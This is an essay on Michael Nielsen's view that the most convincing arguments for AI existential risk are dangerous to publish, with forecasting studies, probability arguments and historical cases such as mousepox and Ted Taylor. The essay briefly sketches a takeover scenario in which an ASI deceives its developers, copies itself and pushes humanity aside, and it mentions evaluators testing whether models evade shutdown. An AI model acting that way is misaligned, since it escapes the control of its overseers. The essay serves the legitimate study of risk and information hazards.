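# Michael Nielsen on why the most convincing arguments for AI existential risk may be dangerous to publish

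## Nielsen's 2023 essay and the disagreement it tries to explain

Existential risk (xrisk) from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe. The debate centers on artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some distinguished scientists think ASI could end humanity, while equally distinguished scientists dismiss the idea.

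On September 18, 2023, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen published *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He believes the risk is real, but argues that the most convincing case for it, a detailed path to catastrophe that readers could check for themselves, would help bring the catastrophe about. He therefore thinks people who warn about artificial superintelligence should stay vague, even though critics complain that they do.

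Little in Nielsen's earlier career suggests he would favor withholding knowledge. He wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing (2000) with Isaac Chuang. His book *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) argued for open science, the movement to share research freely. In 2015 he put a textbook on neural networks online, which by his count has had seven million users. He works at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that supports scientific research. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, a talk he prepared for a workshop two months after the essay, he said that the question of speeding up science and technology was behind nearly all his work, and that he had begun to doubt whether speeding them up was a good idea at all.

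Nielsen had set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about ASI, and needed several months. He wrote up the result as an imagined interview, condensing conversations with many people into a single questioner, because he felt a conventional essay would imply more confidence than the subject allows. The questioner soon asks for his "probability of doom", the term people in AI circles use for the chance of catastrophe. He declines to give a number because the outcome depends on what people choose to do, and he had grown tired of hearing people at AI companies quote one as if they had no influence over the outcome. Early in the essay, he also doubts that his reasons for concern will change anyone's mind, which leads him to ask why minds are so hard to change on this subject.

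### Time dilation and the two tribes

Nielsen compares the disagreement over xrisk with physicists' response to time dilation, the prediction of Einstein's theory of relativity that a moving clock runs slow relative to a stationary one. As a teenager, Nielsen recoiled from the idea, but he accepted it because there were too many facts he could not explain without it. Physicists had settled the matter long before, with what he calls remarkable speed. He says AI experts are divided on xrisk roughly as physicists would have been if they had split into two tribes, one believing in time dilation and the other not.

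In Nielsen's experience, people in the debate change their minds about small things. On how large the risk is, they tend to keep their initial hunch, whether worried or not, until their friends think differently. He concludes that many people choose their position by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". In a footnote, he acknowledges that concern about xrisk often rises gradually, but he attributes this to the danger starting to seem more concrete rather than to decisive evidence.

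Nielsen says he first assumed that the work on both sides of the xrisk debate was poor. He came to think that the arguments for and against xrisk are weak because the problem itself is extremely hard. Similarly, very able physicists still cannot agree on what happens when someone measures a quantum system. If the evidence is that thin, going along with people you trust is often sensible.

The comparison with time dilation is a little unfair to the AI experts, because physicists can test time dilation by flying a clock on an airplane. Xrisk is a forecast about something that has never happened and that depends on choices nobody has made yet, and the one observation that would prove the worriers right would come too late to be useful. Quantum measurement is the better of Nielsen's two parallels. Still, the contrast with time dilation shows that the xrisk debate lacks evidence that would force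 the losing side to concede.

Nielsen later revised part of his diagnosis. In a 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk*, he calls it too glib to explain the split by self-interest, because many prominent people who worry about the risk have passed up fortunes they could have made building ASI, and the skeptics want to survive as much as anyone else does. He now attributes the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions.

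### Eight weeks of argument

Nielsen was reporting an impression, but a forecasting tournament held a few months before he published it had come close to testing it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction) to estimate the odds of various disasters to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

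In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It used an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts in the field. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video call. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

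The median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group went from 25% to 20%. The debate explains less of that drop than it seems to, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

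Misunderstanding explains little of this disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

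What did separate the groups was the kind of argument they would accept. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics mostly did not, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them. That bears directly on Nielsen's puzzle, because it means that one side was asking for just the sort of concreteness that he thinks dangerous to supply, at least where the demonstration is a working method of destruction. (An evaluator can show that a model resists shutdown without handing anyone a weapon.)

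There is some support for "tribe" here too. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn would have been whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is mostly reasonable, since when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something new.

The study's results should be read cautiously, since it had only 22 participants and the organizers picked them because they disagreed. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, also referred some of the concerned group. The study set a very high bar for catastrophe, counting only extinction or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. When the organizers asked instead about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were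 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned. A good part of the disagreement was therefore about when and how badly things go wrong, which leaves a middle ground that a dispute over time dilation would not have.

The participants were arguing about the AI of early 2023, and later results haven't shown which side was right. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament, on AI and other risks, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. In May and June 2026 the institute put different questions to a larger panel, and it reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Comparing these figures with the 2023 ones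 can't show a trend, because the event is different. The two groups' disagreement isn't about whether AI will do serious harm, since superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts, at 70% to 62%, about a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

In a newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares polled a different audience, people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for another 35, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered both before and after the event. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the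 risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The size of the shift means little because the audience chose to attend a talk about extinction, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The pattern of who changed their minds is more interesting. Nielsen's doubt that arguments change anyone's mind looks too strong for newcomers and about right for people who already know the arguments. Estimates did not vary noticeably with familiarity before the talk, but afterward newcomers were more worried than those who already knew the arguments.

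### Recipes for ruin and dual-use knowledge

Nielsen uses "xrisk" more loosely than the forecasters did. He often includes catastrophes that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, partly because these could set off wars and breakdowns that lead to extinction. Most people picture disaster coming from loss of control, in which an ASI acts against human interests and nobody can stop it. Nielsen finds that plausible, but wishes people would pay more attention to misuse. If a rogue ASI could use some capability to take over the world, a person with an obedient ASI could probably do great damage with the same capability.

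Nielsen calls the worst case a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap, easily followed procedure that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. He introduces it by imagining asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a recipe with which a bright teenager, given $10,000 and a month, could destroy the world without arousing suspicion. This question is about physics and existing technology, not AI. A second question, whether an ASI could find the recipe, arises only if the answer to the first might be yes. Separating the two keeps the discussion from getting stuck on what godlike machines can do. It also shows how much people's hunches differ before anyone mentions AI. Many of the people Nielsen asked could not conceive of such a recipe, while quite a few imaginative scientists found it plausible.

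Nielsen suspects that science might turn one up because he thinks deep understanding of nature is always dual use, with both beneficial and harmful applications. Such understanding makes it easier for people to shape the world to their purposes, whatever those are. His usual example is quantum mechanics, which underlies much of modern chemistry, medicine, materials science and computing, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He doesn't think people could have invented the transistor without also discovering how to make the hydrogen bomb. For the same reason, he expects it to be very hard to build AI systems that have the helpful capabilities without the harmful ones.

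Nielsen states this premise more strongly in some places than in others. Understanding is "always" dual use "in a sense" in the 2023 essay, "tends to be" dual use in the workshop remarks, and by 2025 is dual use without qualification. The weakest version is hard to deny for theories as general as quantum mechanics. It is less obvious for narrow findings, many of which have no harmful use that anyone has thought of. The quantum mechanics example also falls well short of a recipe for ruin. The theory has been in textbooks for generations, yet a bomb still takes scarce material and a great deal of money, which, as Nielsen notes, is why controls on nuclear weapons are workable at all. To get from dual use to ruin, he must also assume that some destructive technology is cheap to build once you know how. He believes this may well be true, but says plainly that he doesn't know.

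In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. He distinguishes many kinds of information hazard, and two of them matter here. A data hazard lies in specific details, while an idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be enough for a capable person to work out the details alone. For example, telling a child "Your present is on top of the wardrobe" is a data hazard to the surprise. "Parents usually hide the presents somewhere in the house" is an idea hazard, because a determined child could then search the house and find them. Both are only risks, as the research group Convergence Analysis stresses in *What are information hazards?*, and the child may never go looking.

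Someone who wants to prove that ASI could end humanity therefore has to think about what the proof would teach its readers. This is one of three obstacles that, in Nielsen's view, make it hard to argue well either for or against xrisk. He calls them persuasion paradoxes:

1. The more concretely an argument describes a path to extinction, the more it helps someone follow that path.
2. The stronger an argument for xrisk is, the more likely people are to act on it and so avert the danger it describes.
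3. Any path to extinction that people can already describe in detail is, by definition, one that doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find.

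## Why the most convincing argument would also be the most dangerous

Nielsen illustrates the first paradox with an antimatter bomb. Antimatter and ordinary matter destroy each other on contact and release a huge amount of energy, but physicists can make only tiny amounts of antimatter, at great expense. A warning that an ASI might one day find a cheap way for almost anyone to build such a bomb would be far less convincing than working instructions, because a doubter could check the instructions. But publishing them would also let every reader build the bomb.

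The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The most persuasive case for xrisk is a concrete path to extinction whose steps readers can check.
2. Those same steps give uplift, meaning extra ability to cause harm, to any reader who wants to follow them.
3. Therefore, improving the case in this way adds to the risk.

Nielsen goes further and says people should avoid making such arguments entirely, or even working on them. This is a stronger claim because a publication can increase a risk in one way and reduce it in another.

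Nielsen thinks even a partial recipe would be dangerous. An argument could fill in a few of the steps that an ASI would have to work out, for example by showing that antimatter is a little easier to make than people had thought. He compares someone worried about AI risk to an employee whose boss asks them to make the case for their own firing, which is a good time for "strategic incompetence". An AI investor had complained to him that "The doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". Nielsen understands the frustration, but calls the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

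The point about intermediate steps applies to a lot of research, since almost any result in physics or biology might be a step toward something terrible. Unlike an ordinary physicist, someone worried about existential risk picks out the steps that lead to catastrophe and says where they lead. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, because pointing to an especially potent idea can add to the risk even when the idea is already public. A well-researched warning helps someone who wants to do harm by narrowing the countless methods they would otherwise have to search through.

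Nielsen now applies this to himself. In January 2026 he gave a talk that included a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics. He cut that section when he published the text as *Which Future?* (2026), although everything in it was public knowledge. He describes the subject as "damned if you do, damned if you don't", because critics can call a warning too vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them. He decided it was better to leave them out. This is stricter than his earlier practice, since the published text of his 2025 talk cited particular virus experiments.

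### The temptation to prove it

The danger begins with the research, because a scientist who is told that recipes for ruin are mere speculation may want to prove that one exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), written three months after the essay, Nielsen admits that he feels this pull "all-too-strongly". He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who spoke of "the glitter of nuclear weapons" and found it "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". Nielsen grants that finding such a recipe would be an immensely interesting puzzle, but concludes that "we ought to resist".

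A researcher who solved the puzzle might plan to keep the answer secret, but Bostrom points out that anyone who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it. Announcing only that a recipe exists isn't safe either, because knowing that something is possible makes it more likely that others will succeed in copying it. (The weapons designer Ted Taylor came close to this when he said publicly that he knew a way to make a bomb too simple to describe.)

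Nielsen's advice discourages the most direct way of finding out whether recipes for ruin exist, which hinders people who might build defenses as well as people who might build weapons.

Nielsen gives one example that is harmless to publish, an imagined planet with sands of magnesium and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires. Its inhabitants would have no experience of fire and no reason to fear it. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread through the sand and consumed everything in its path. The example is concrete, and a chemist could check it (Nielsen has done only basic sanity checks), yet nobody on Earth can use it. So the second premise doesn't hold for every checkable path to extinction. But the example shows only that a civilization could live in such danger without suspecting it, not whether ours does, which is what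 people care about.

### Stories and working procedures

The first premise has a different weakness, which is that detail can persuade people without giving them a good reason to be persuaded. The relevant rule of probability is simple. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every detail you add to a forecast is one more thing that has to come true, so it can only lower the probability of the whole. People often judge the longer story more likely anyway, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

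In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that even professional forecasters gave a detailed scenario a higher probability than one of its parts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate, a geometric mean, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a plausible reason for the suspension, and that seems to have influenced them more than the fact that a second event also had to happen.

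A detailed story about AI killing everyone could affect readers in the same way. If it raises their estimate of the risk only because it is coherent, they have made a mistake that the author helped cause.

Unlike a forecast, working instructions let a reader verify every step and so know that the thing is possible. The reader then only has to ask whether anyone will do it and whether anyone can stop them. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this when they say that scenarios can help establish that an outcome is feasible, but can badly mislead people who use them as the main way to judge how probable it is. Nielsen also knows that a good story proves little. He notes that plenty of science fiction has convincing faster-than-light travel, even though such travel would cause severe problems in our universe.

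The first premise is therefore true of verified procedures and mostly false of stories, or at least it should be false of them. So a half-finished path is the worst thing someone worried about AI risk could publish, because each working step gives some uplift as soon as it appears, but the path proves nothing about extinction until it is complete.

Critics can misuse scenarios too. Tversky and Kahneman note that people who think in scenarios give more weight to outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps than to equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If ASI could cause a catastrophe by a hundred different routes, each might look far-fetched when spelled out, but the total risk might still be worrying even after a critic had refuted one of them.

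### Who could follow the path

How much a detailed path to catastrophe helps someone cause harm depends on who is reading. Instructions for making an antimatter bomb cheaply would help a malicious person working at home. In a typical loss-of-control story, an ASI deceives its developers, copies itself to other computers, gathers money and machines, and pushes humanity aside. No present reader can carry out that plan, because it requires an ASI and none exists yet. An ASI could follow the plan but would hardly need the help. A weaker AI system might need it, which is a reason for some care. If the story also explains how to make the weapon that the ASI uses, that part would help human readers too, but an author can leave it out and keep the rest.

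So the first paradox gives little reason to keep loss-of-control stories vague. Nielsen needs the third paradox, about superhuman intelligence, to explain why those stories are vague. If an ASI's advantage lies in seeing possibilities we miss, we can't list those possibilities in advance. Nielsen compares this to the trouble novelists have writing characters much cleverer than themselves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future".

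People can rule out some things that an ASI might do, even though they can't say what it will do. As Nielsen says, an ASI won't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or violate the laws of physics, and it probably won't find fast general solutions to certain problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

When a critic asks for details, the worrier under the first paradox refuses to give them, and the critic may reasonably suspect a bluff. Under the third, the worrier is unable to give them, which is less impressive but doesn't require the critic to trust that a secret exists. A path that humans can describe may still be dangerous, since an ASI could use it or help a person use it, but under the third paradox it is a poor guide to what *superhuman* intelligence adds.

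Nielsen himself has moved in this direction. When he listed the paradoxes again in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he put the one about superhuman intelligence at the top and said that the three are a barrier to the usual kind of reasoning, "especially the first". He contrasts ASI with the atomic bomb. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein didn't go to President Roosevelt with a hunch. They had detailed claims about the physics, about German trade policy and about what American institutions should do. They could make such claims because the physics was within human reach. (It also helped that they were writing to a president and not to a newspaper.)

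Nielsen moved the paradox about dangerous detail to the bottom of the 2024 list and softened its wording. In 2023 he wrote that any "progress" on such an argument creates xrisk. In 2024 he wrote only that most people are "naturally and wisely" hesitant to develop or share such scenarios. The 2024 version is a one-sentence summary, so the milder wording may not mean he became less worried, and in 2026 he still took the danger seriously enough to make cuts to his talk. But the new order fits the debate better, because most published worry about ASI concerns loss of control, where the main problem is that nobody knows the details.

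### When a warning is worth the help it gives

In the second paradox, by contrast, a strong warning may avert the danger. Nielsen suggests that if someone had publicized a convincing argument around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. (Physicists investigated this possibility in a 1946 study and correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.) His real example is climate change, where fear helped drive investment in renewable energy. When he wrote, renewable energy was typically growing by about 15% a year, while fossil fuels grew by a few percent at most.

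This makes the debate hard to settle, because a successful warning prevents the disaster that would have shown it was correct. It also counts against the advice never to publish. The imaginary argument about the atmosphere describes a path to extinction in full detail, but publishing it would almost certainly have been right, because only a few governments could have followed that path and none of them wanted extinction.

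Nielsen points out that the first two paradoxes don't contradict each other, since some arguments can create risk while others avert it. A single publication can also do both, so whether to publish it depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of some catastrophe is 1%. Publishing a detailed warning would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points by persuading people to take precautions, and raise it by 0.1 points by helping someone misuse the details. The risk would fall to 0.9%, so publishing would be worthwhile. If misuse added 0.2 points, the effects would cancel, and if it added more, the author should not publish.

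"Never publish" is therefore a claim about the size of the harms and benefits, which neither Nielsen nor Bostrom estimates. Bostrom's paper expressly leaves aside how the harms of information compare with its benefits, though he says people must address that question before drawing conclusions about policy.

For a true recipe for ruin, though, the danger of publishing exceeds the possible benefit by so much that a careful estimate is unnecessary. Suppose that ten million people read it, and only one reader in a hundred million is both willing and able to follow it. The chance that at least one of them is such a reader is nearly 10%. In the example above, persuasion could remove at most the 1% risk that already existed. Nielsen's rule is almost impossible to rebut here, but it gets weaker as a path demands more money, skill or scarce material.

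His case is also stronger if the alternative to a detailed warning is a vague one rather than silence. If, in the same example, a vague warning lowered the risk by 0.15 percentage points and helped nobody misuse anything, the remaining risk would be 0.85%, which is lower than the 0.9% left by the detailed version. The author then has to justify the details by the extra persuasion they provide, which may be small. Being too vague is also easier to correct than publishing too much, because an author can add details later but can't take them back.

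### What silence shows

In a footnote, Nielsen considers the objection that people worried about ASI "don't have any detailed, concrete scenarios." He thinks this would be a reasonable objection to concerns about a meteor strike or a natural pandemic, but finds it much less compelling for ASI because there are good reasons to avoid making such scenarios at all.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows when he is right. Suppose you start out 10% confident that a certain danger is real, and that nobody has published a convincing path to it. If the danger isn't real, there is no such path to publish, so silence is certain. The formula is then

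P(real | silence) = 0.1 × P(silence | real) / [0.1 × P(silence | real) + 0.9].

If people would publish the path half the time when the danger is real, P(silence | real) is 0.5, and your confidence should fall from 10% to about 5.3%. If they would publish it only 5% of the time, P(silence | real) is 0.95, and your confidence should fall only to about 9.5%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the less likely people are to publish a real path, the less their silence should lower your confidence.

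Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove a general version of this result. Roughly, failing to find a good argument for a claim should lower your confidence in it if you are unsure how many good arguments exist, the claim is more probable the more there are, and you are more likely to find one when there are more. Restraint undermines the last condition, because if everyone who knows a good argument keeps it private, you are about as likely to hear nothing whether there are ten such arguments or none. Madsen and Yousefi, who also use a Bayesian model to study silence, suggest that a source's silence often reflects a conflict between motives. Someone who wants to convince you but also wants to keep a weapon out of circulation has such a conflict.

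Nielsen's footnote is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Suppose twenty people have independently found a path to catastrophe and each has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 64%. If you were initially 10% confident that twenty people had found such a path, continued silence should lower your confidence to about 3.8%. One careless or boastful person is enough to break the silence, so discretion is a poor explanation for the lack of a published recipe if many people could find one today, and a better explanation if only a few people know one. If the path is beyond present human ability, nobody has anything to publish, and the silence is almost no evidence about whether the danger is real.

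The same reasoning applies to arguments against the danger. Eva and Hartmann warn against selectively counting the lack of arguments for a claim while ignoring the lack of arguments against it. Nielsen was somewhat surprised that, among works arguing that ASI poses only ordinary kinds of risk that humanity knows how to handle, he couldn't find one as deep as the best books on the danger. He doesn't make much of this gap, which also has an innocent explanation, since "the sky is not falling" isn't an obvious subject for a serious book.

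A vague warning is still only weak evidence for the risk. Suppose people would issue vague warnings 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, because new technologies always attract some alarm. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real, hearing such a warning should raise that to about 11%. Someone who follows Nielsen's advice keeps the details from the few people who would use them, but gives everyone else very little reason to change their minds and no way to check what that person knows.

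## When published warnings have helped or stopped builders

Nielsen's main example of a warning that helped builders comes from Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons. Taylor feared that terrorists could make a bomb from stolen material, and he told the writer John McPhee, who published their conversations in *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). Taylor's remark about a bomb too simple to describe comes from that book. He mentioned some ingredients but withheld the method.

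At least two readers then worked out designs. Nielsen identifies them as Peter Zimmerman, a physicist, and John Aristotle Phillips, then an undergraduate at Princeton. Nielsen suspects that recipes for ruin work like demons' true names in folk stories, where saying the name can be enough to summon the demon.

As far as anyone knows, nobody has built either design. Nielsen thinks this may be because fissile material, the fuel of a nuclear bomb, is still hard to get. So the case supports the claim that even a hint can help a capable reader, but the hint helped with the design, which wasn't the bottleneck. Taylor also wanted governments to guard the material better. A warning that achieves this can reduce the risk by more than a paper design increases it.

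It isn't clear how much the two men needed Taylor either. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Taylor may have mainly given his readers a reason to try. Neither of the two men meant any harm. Phillips wanted to show that a terrorist could design a bomb, and Nielsen says scientists should resist this temptation to prove the danger.

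### A warning addressed to the builder

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Leo Szilard had helped write and that was intended only for President Roosevelt. It warned him that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Szilard had spent part of that year urging physicists not to publish their results on chain reactions, in case German scientists learned from them.

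After a private warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb, Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. Six years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Germany never came close to having one. The warning had helped bring about an American bomb, even though no hostile reader ever saw it. Keeping a warning private doesn't prevent this if the recipient can build what it warns about.

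Einstein's letter offered a motive for building a bomb and outlined the physics, but building one also took money, and the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The American effort moved slowly until 1941, when a British study concluded that a bomb was feasible, so the United States might well have built one without the letter.

The Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb, and Nielsen says that Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave at that point. Rotblat later published a warning in the form of a paper showing that Castle Bravo, the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test, had harmed people in the Marshall Islands, which the United States had at first denied. He went on to lead the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which Nielsen credits with helping to make the nuclear treaties possible. Readers could check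 Rotblat's evidence of the harm without learning how to make a cheap bomb.

### The mousepox paper

A case from biology is harder, because the scientists published their method. Cohen (2002), in *Designer Bugs*, describes how Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra set out to sterilize the mice that periodically overrun Australian farms. They planned to use a genetically altered form of mousepox, a virus that doesn't harm people but is closely related to smallpox. In January 1998 their altered virus killed all ten mice in a test, although that strain of mouse normally survives mousepox. By November they knew it also killed more than half of the mice they had vaccinated. If the same change worked in smallpox, it might defeat the vaccine that governments would depend on in an attack.

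The team was unsure whether to publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, they consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The Australian government didn't object, since the work didn't violate the treaty banning biological weapons. *Killer virus*, a *New Scientist* report from January 2001, adds that the team also consulted the Department of Defence and decided to publish only after considerable thought, because they wanted to warn people. The paper appeared in February 2001, more than two years after the vaccine result.

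*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) sets out the arguments for and against publication. The government preferred publication mainly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could do. Critics replied that telling the world how someone might alter smallpox could only be dangerous. Other scientists at the same institution said the result was predictable and the team should never have done the experiment.

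If the result was predictable, the paper was less help to weapon builders than it seemed. Jackson himself said that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related rabbit virus. But those papers hadn't caused a scandal. A much larger audience learned from the mousepox paper why the effect mattered, which is useful both for planning a defense and for finding a weapon.

The mousepox paper does seem to have persuaded people, as Nielsen's first premise predicts. In 1997 the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block led a study for the US government on how genetic engineering might produce new biological weapons. Critics told him it was too futuristic to bother with. After the paper came out, Block told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved that someone did this", because people had needed at least one real example. Block was not neutral, since the experiment had vindicated him, but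 his critics had been asking for this kind of evidence. Some experts also credit the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, since it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

Others built on the experiment too. In 2003 an American researcher, Mark Buller, made a deadlier version of the virus that killed every vaccinated mouse he gave it to. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor*, that his whole purpose was to contribute to the country's biodefense, and that he had received hate mail. Biosecurity worries had completely overshadowed the Australians' work on pest control. Their employer shut the project down before it was finished, according to case material from the Federation of American Scientists.

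There is no public evidence that anyone has used the mousepox paper to make a weapon. Obtaining smallpox was a large obstacle, because after its eradication only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially kept the virus. That obstacle may not last, and Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more dangerous as laboratory techniques get cheaper. They think publishing the mousepox result needed a stronger justification than publishing most discoveries, since the worst outcome threatened civilization and the paper supplied much of the information needed to cause it.

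Withholding details also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralize. They kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases until someone developed a treatment, which also kept most other laboratories from working on one. When other laboratories did get hold of the bacterium, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was so different and that antitoxins didn't work. Publishing the sequence would have let other scientists find the mistake sooner.

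### A motive without a method

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, sent a message to Muhammad Atif, its military chief, after reading about biological and chemical weapons. Despite the weapons' extreme danger, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", since its enemies kept saying how worried they were that such weapons were easy to make. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes the message, which was on one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul in 2001. The seller said they came from Atif's office.

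Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have meant the US defense secretary, who in 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. The former CIA director George Tenet says instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both explanations could be true. Osama bin Laden also called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, so the American warnings probably did more to suggest a particular weapon than to make al-Qaeda want one.

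Al-Zawahiri's anthrax program began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, couldn't obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion in 2001 forced him to abandon the laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money but acquired only a harmless strain used to make vaccines.

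The warnings, then, overstated how easy biological weapons are to make. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) argues that discussions of bioterrorism overlook tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing laboratory work, often alongside someone who already knows how. Even supervised students who use standard instructions and ready-made biological parts see many of their experiments fail. This weakens Nielsen's second premise, because a reader can have the right steps and still be unable to carry them out. But the premise may become stronger if ASI reduces the expertise such projects need, as Nielsen expects. An AI system that can watch an experiment and explain what went wrong could provide some of the help a teacher would.

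The al-Qaeda memo raises another problem for Nielsen. The televised warning with the bag of sugar was vague and contained no method, yet it seems to have done harm. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons were useful and started its own program.

Nielsen thinks something similar happened with AI. He says early warnings "seem to have inspired several very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading AI companies. He was close enough to have an informed opinion, since he attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 before declining any further part in it. But he doesn't name or quote anyone.

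Some remarks by OpenAI's founders support Nielsen. In February 2023 Sam Altman, a co-founder, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested many of them in building human-level AI. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn about ASI. Altman said he had also helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky was by then among his fiercest critics. Elon Musk, another co-founder, recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A year later he was helping to fund OpenAI, which aimed to build AI safely.

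These warnings gave people a motive to build ASI. Someone who believes that ASI is coming and could be catastrophic may be tempted to conclude that a responsible person should build it first, and that they are that person. But people learned how to train neural networks from ordinary research and teaching, including Nielsen's own, rather than from the warnings. He says that Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI, and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, credit his free textbook with helping to bring them into the field. The textbook may therefore have given AI companies more practical help than the warnings did.

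Worry about AI may later have given builders a useful method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, a researcher concerned about AI risk, began developing it in the mid-2010s to make AI systems do what people want. Nielsen says it was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT, which helped start the race to ASI. But companies also had commercial reasons to want polite chatbots. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, quickly learned to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Without Christiano, someone else would probably have found a way to prevent such behavior, though perhaps not as soon.

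### Giving up mirror life

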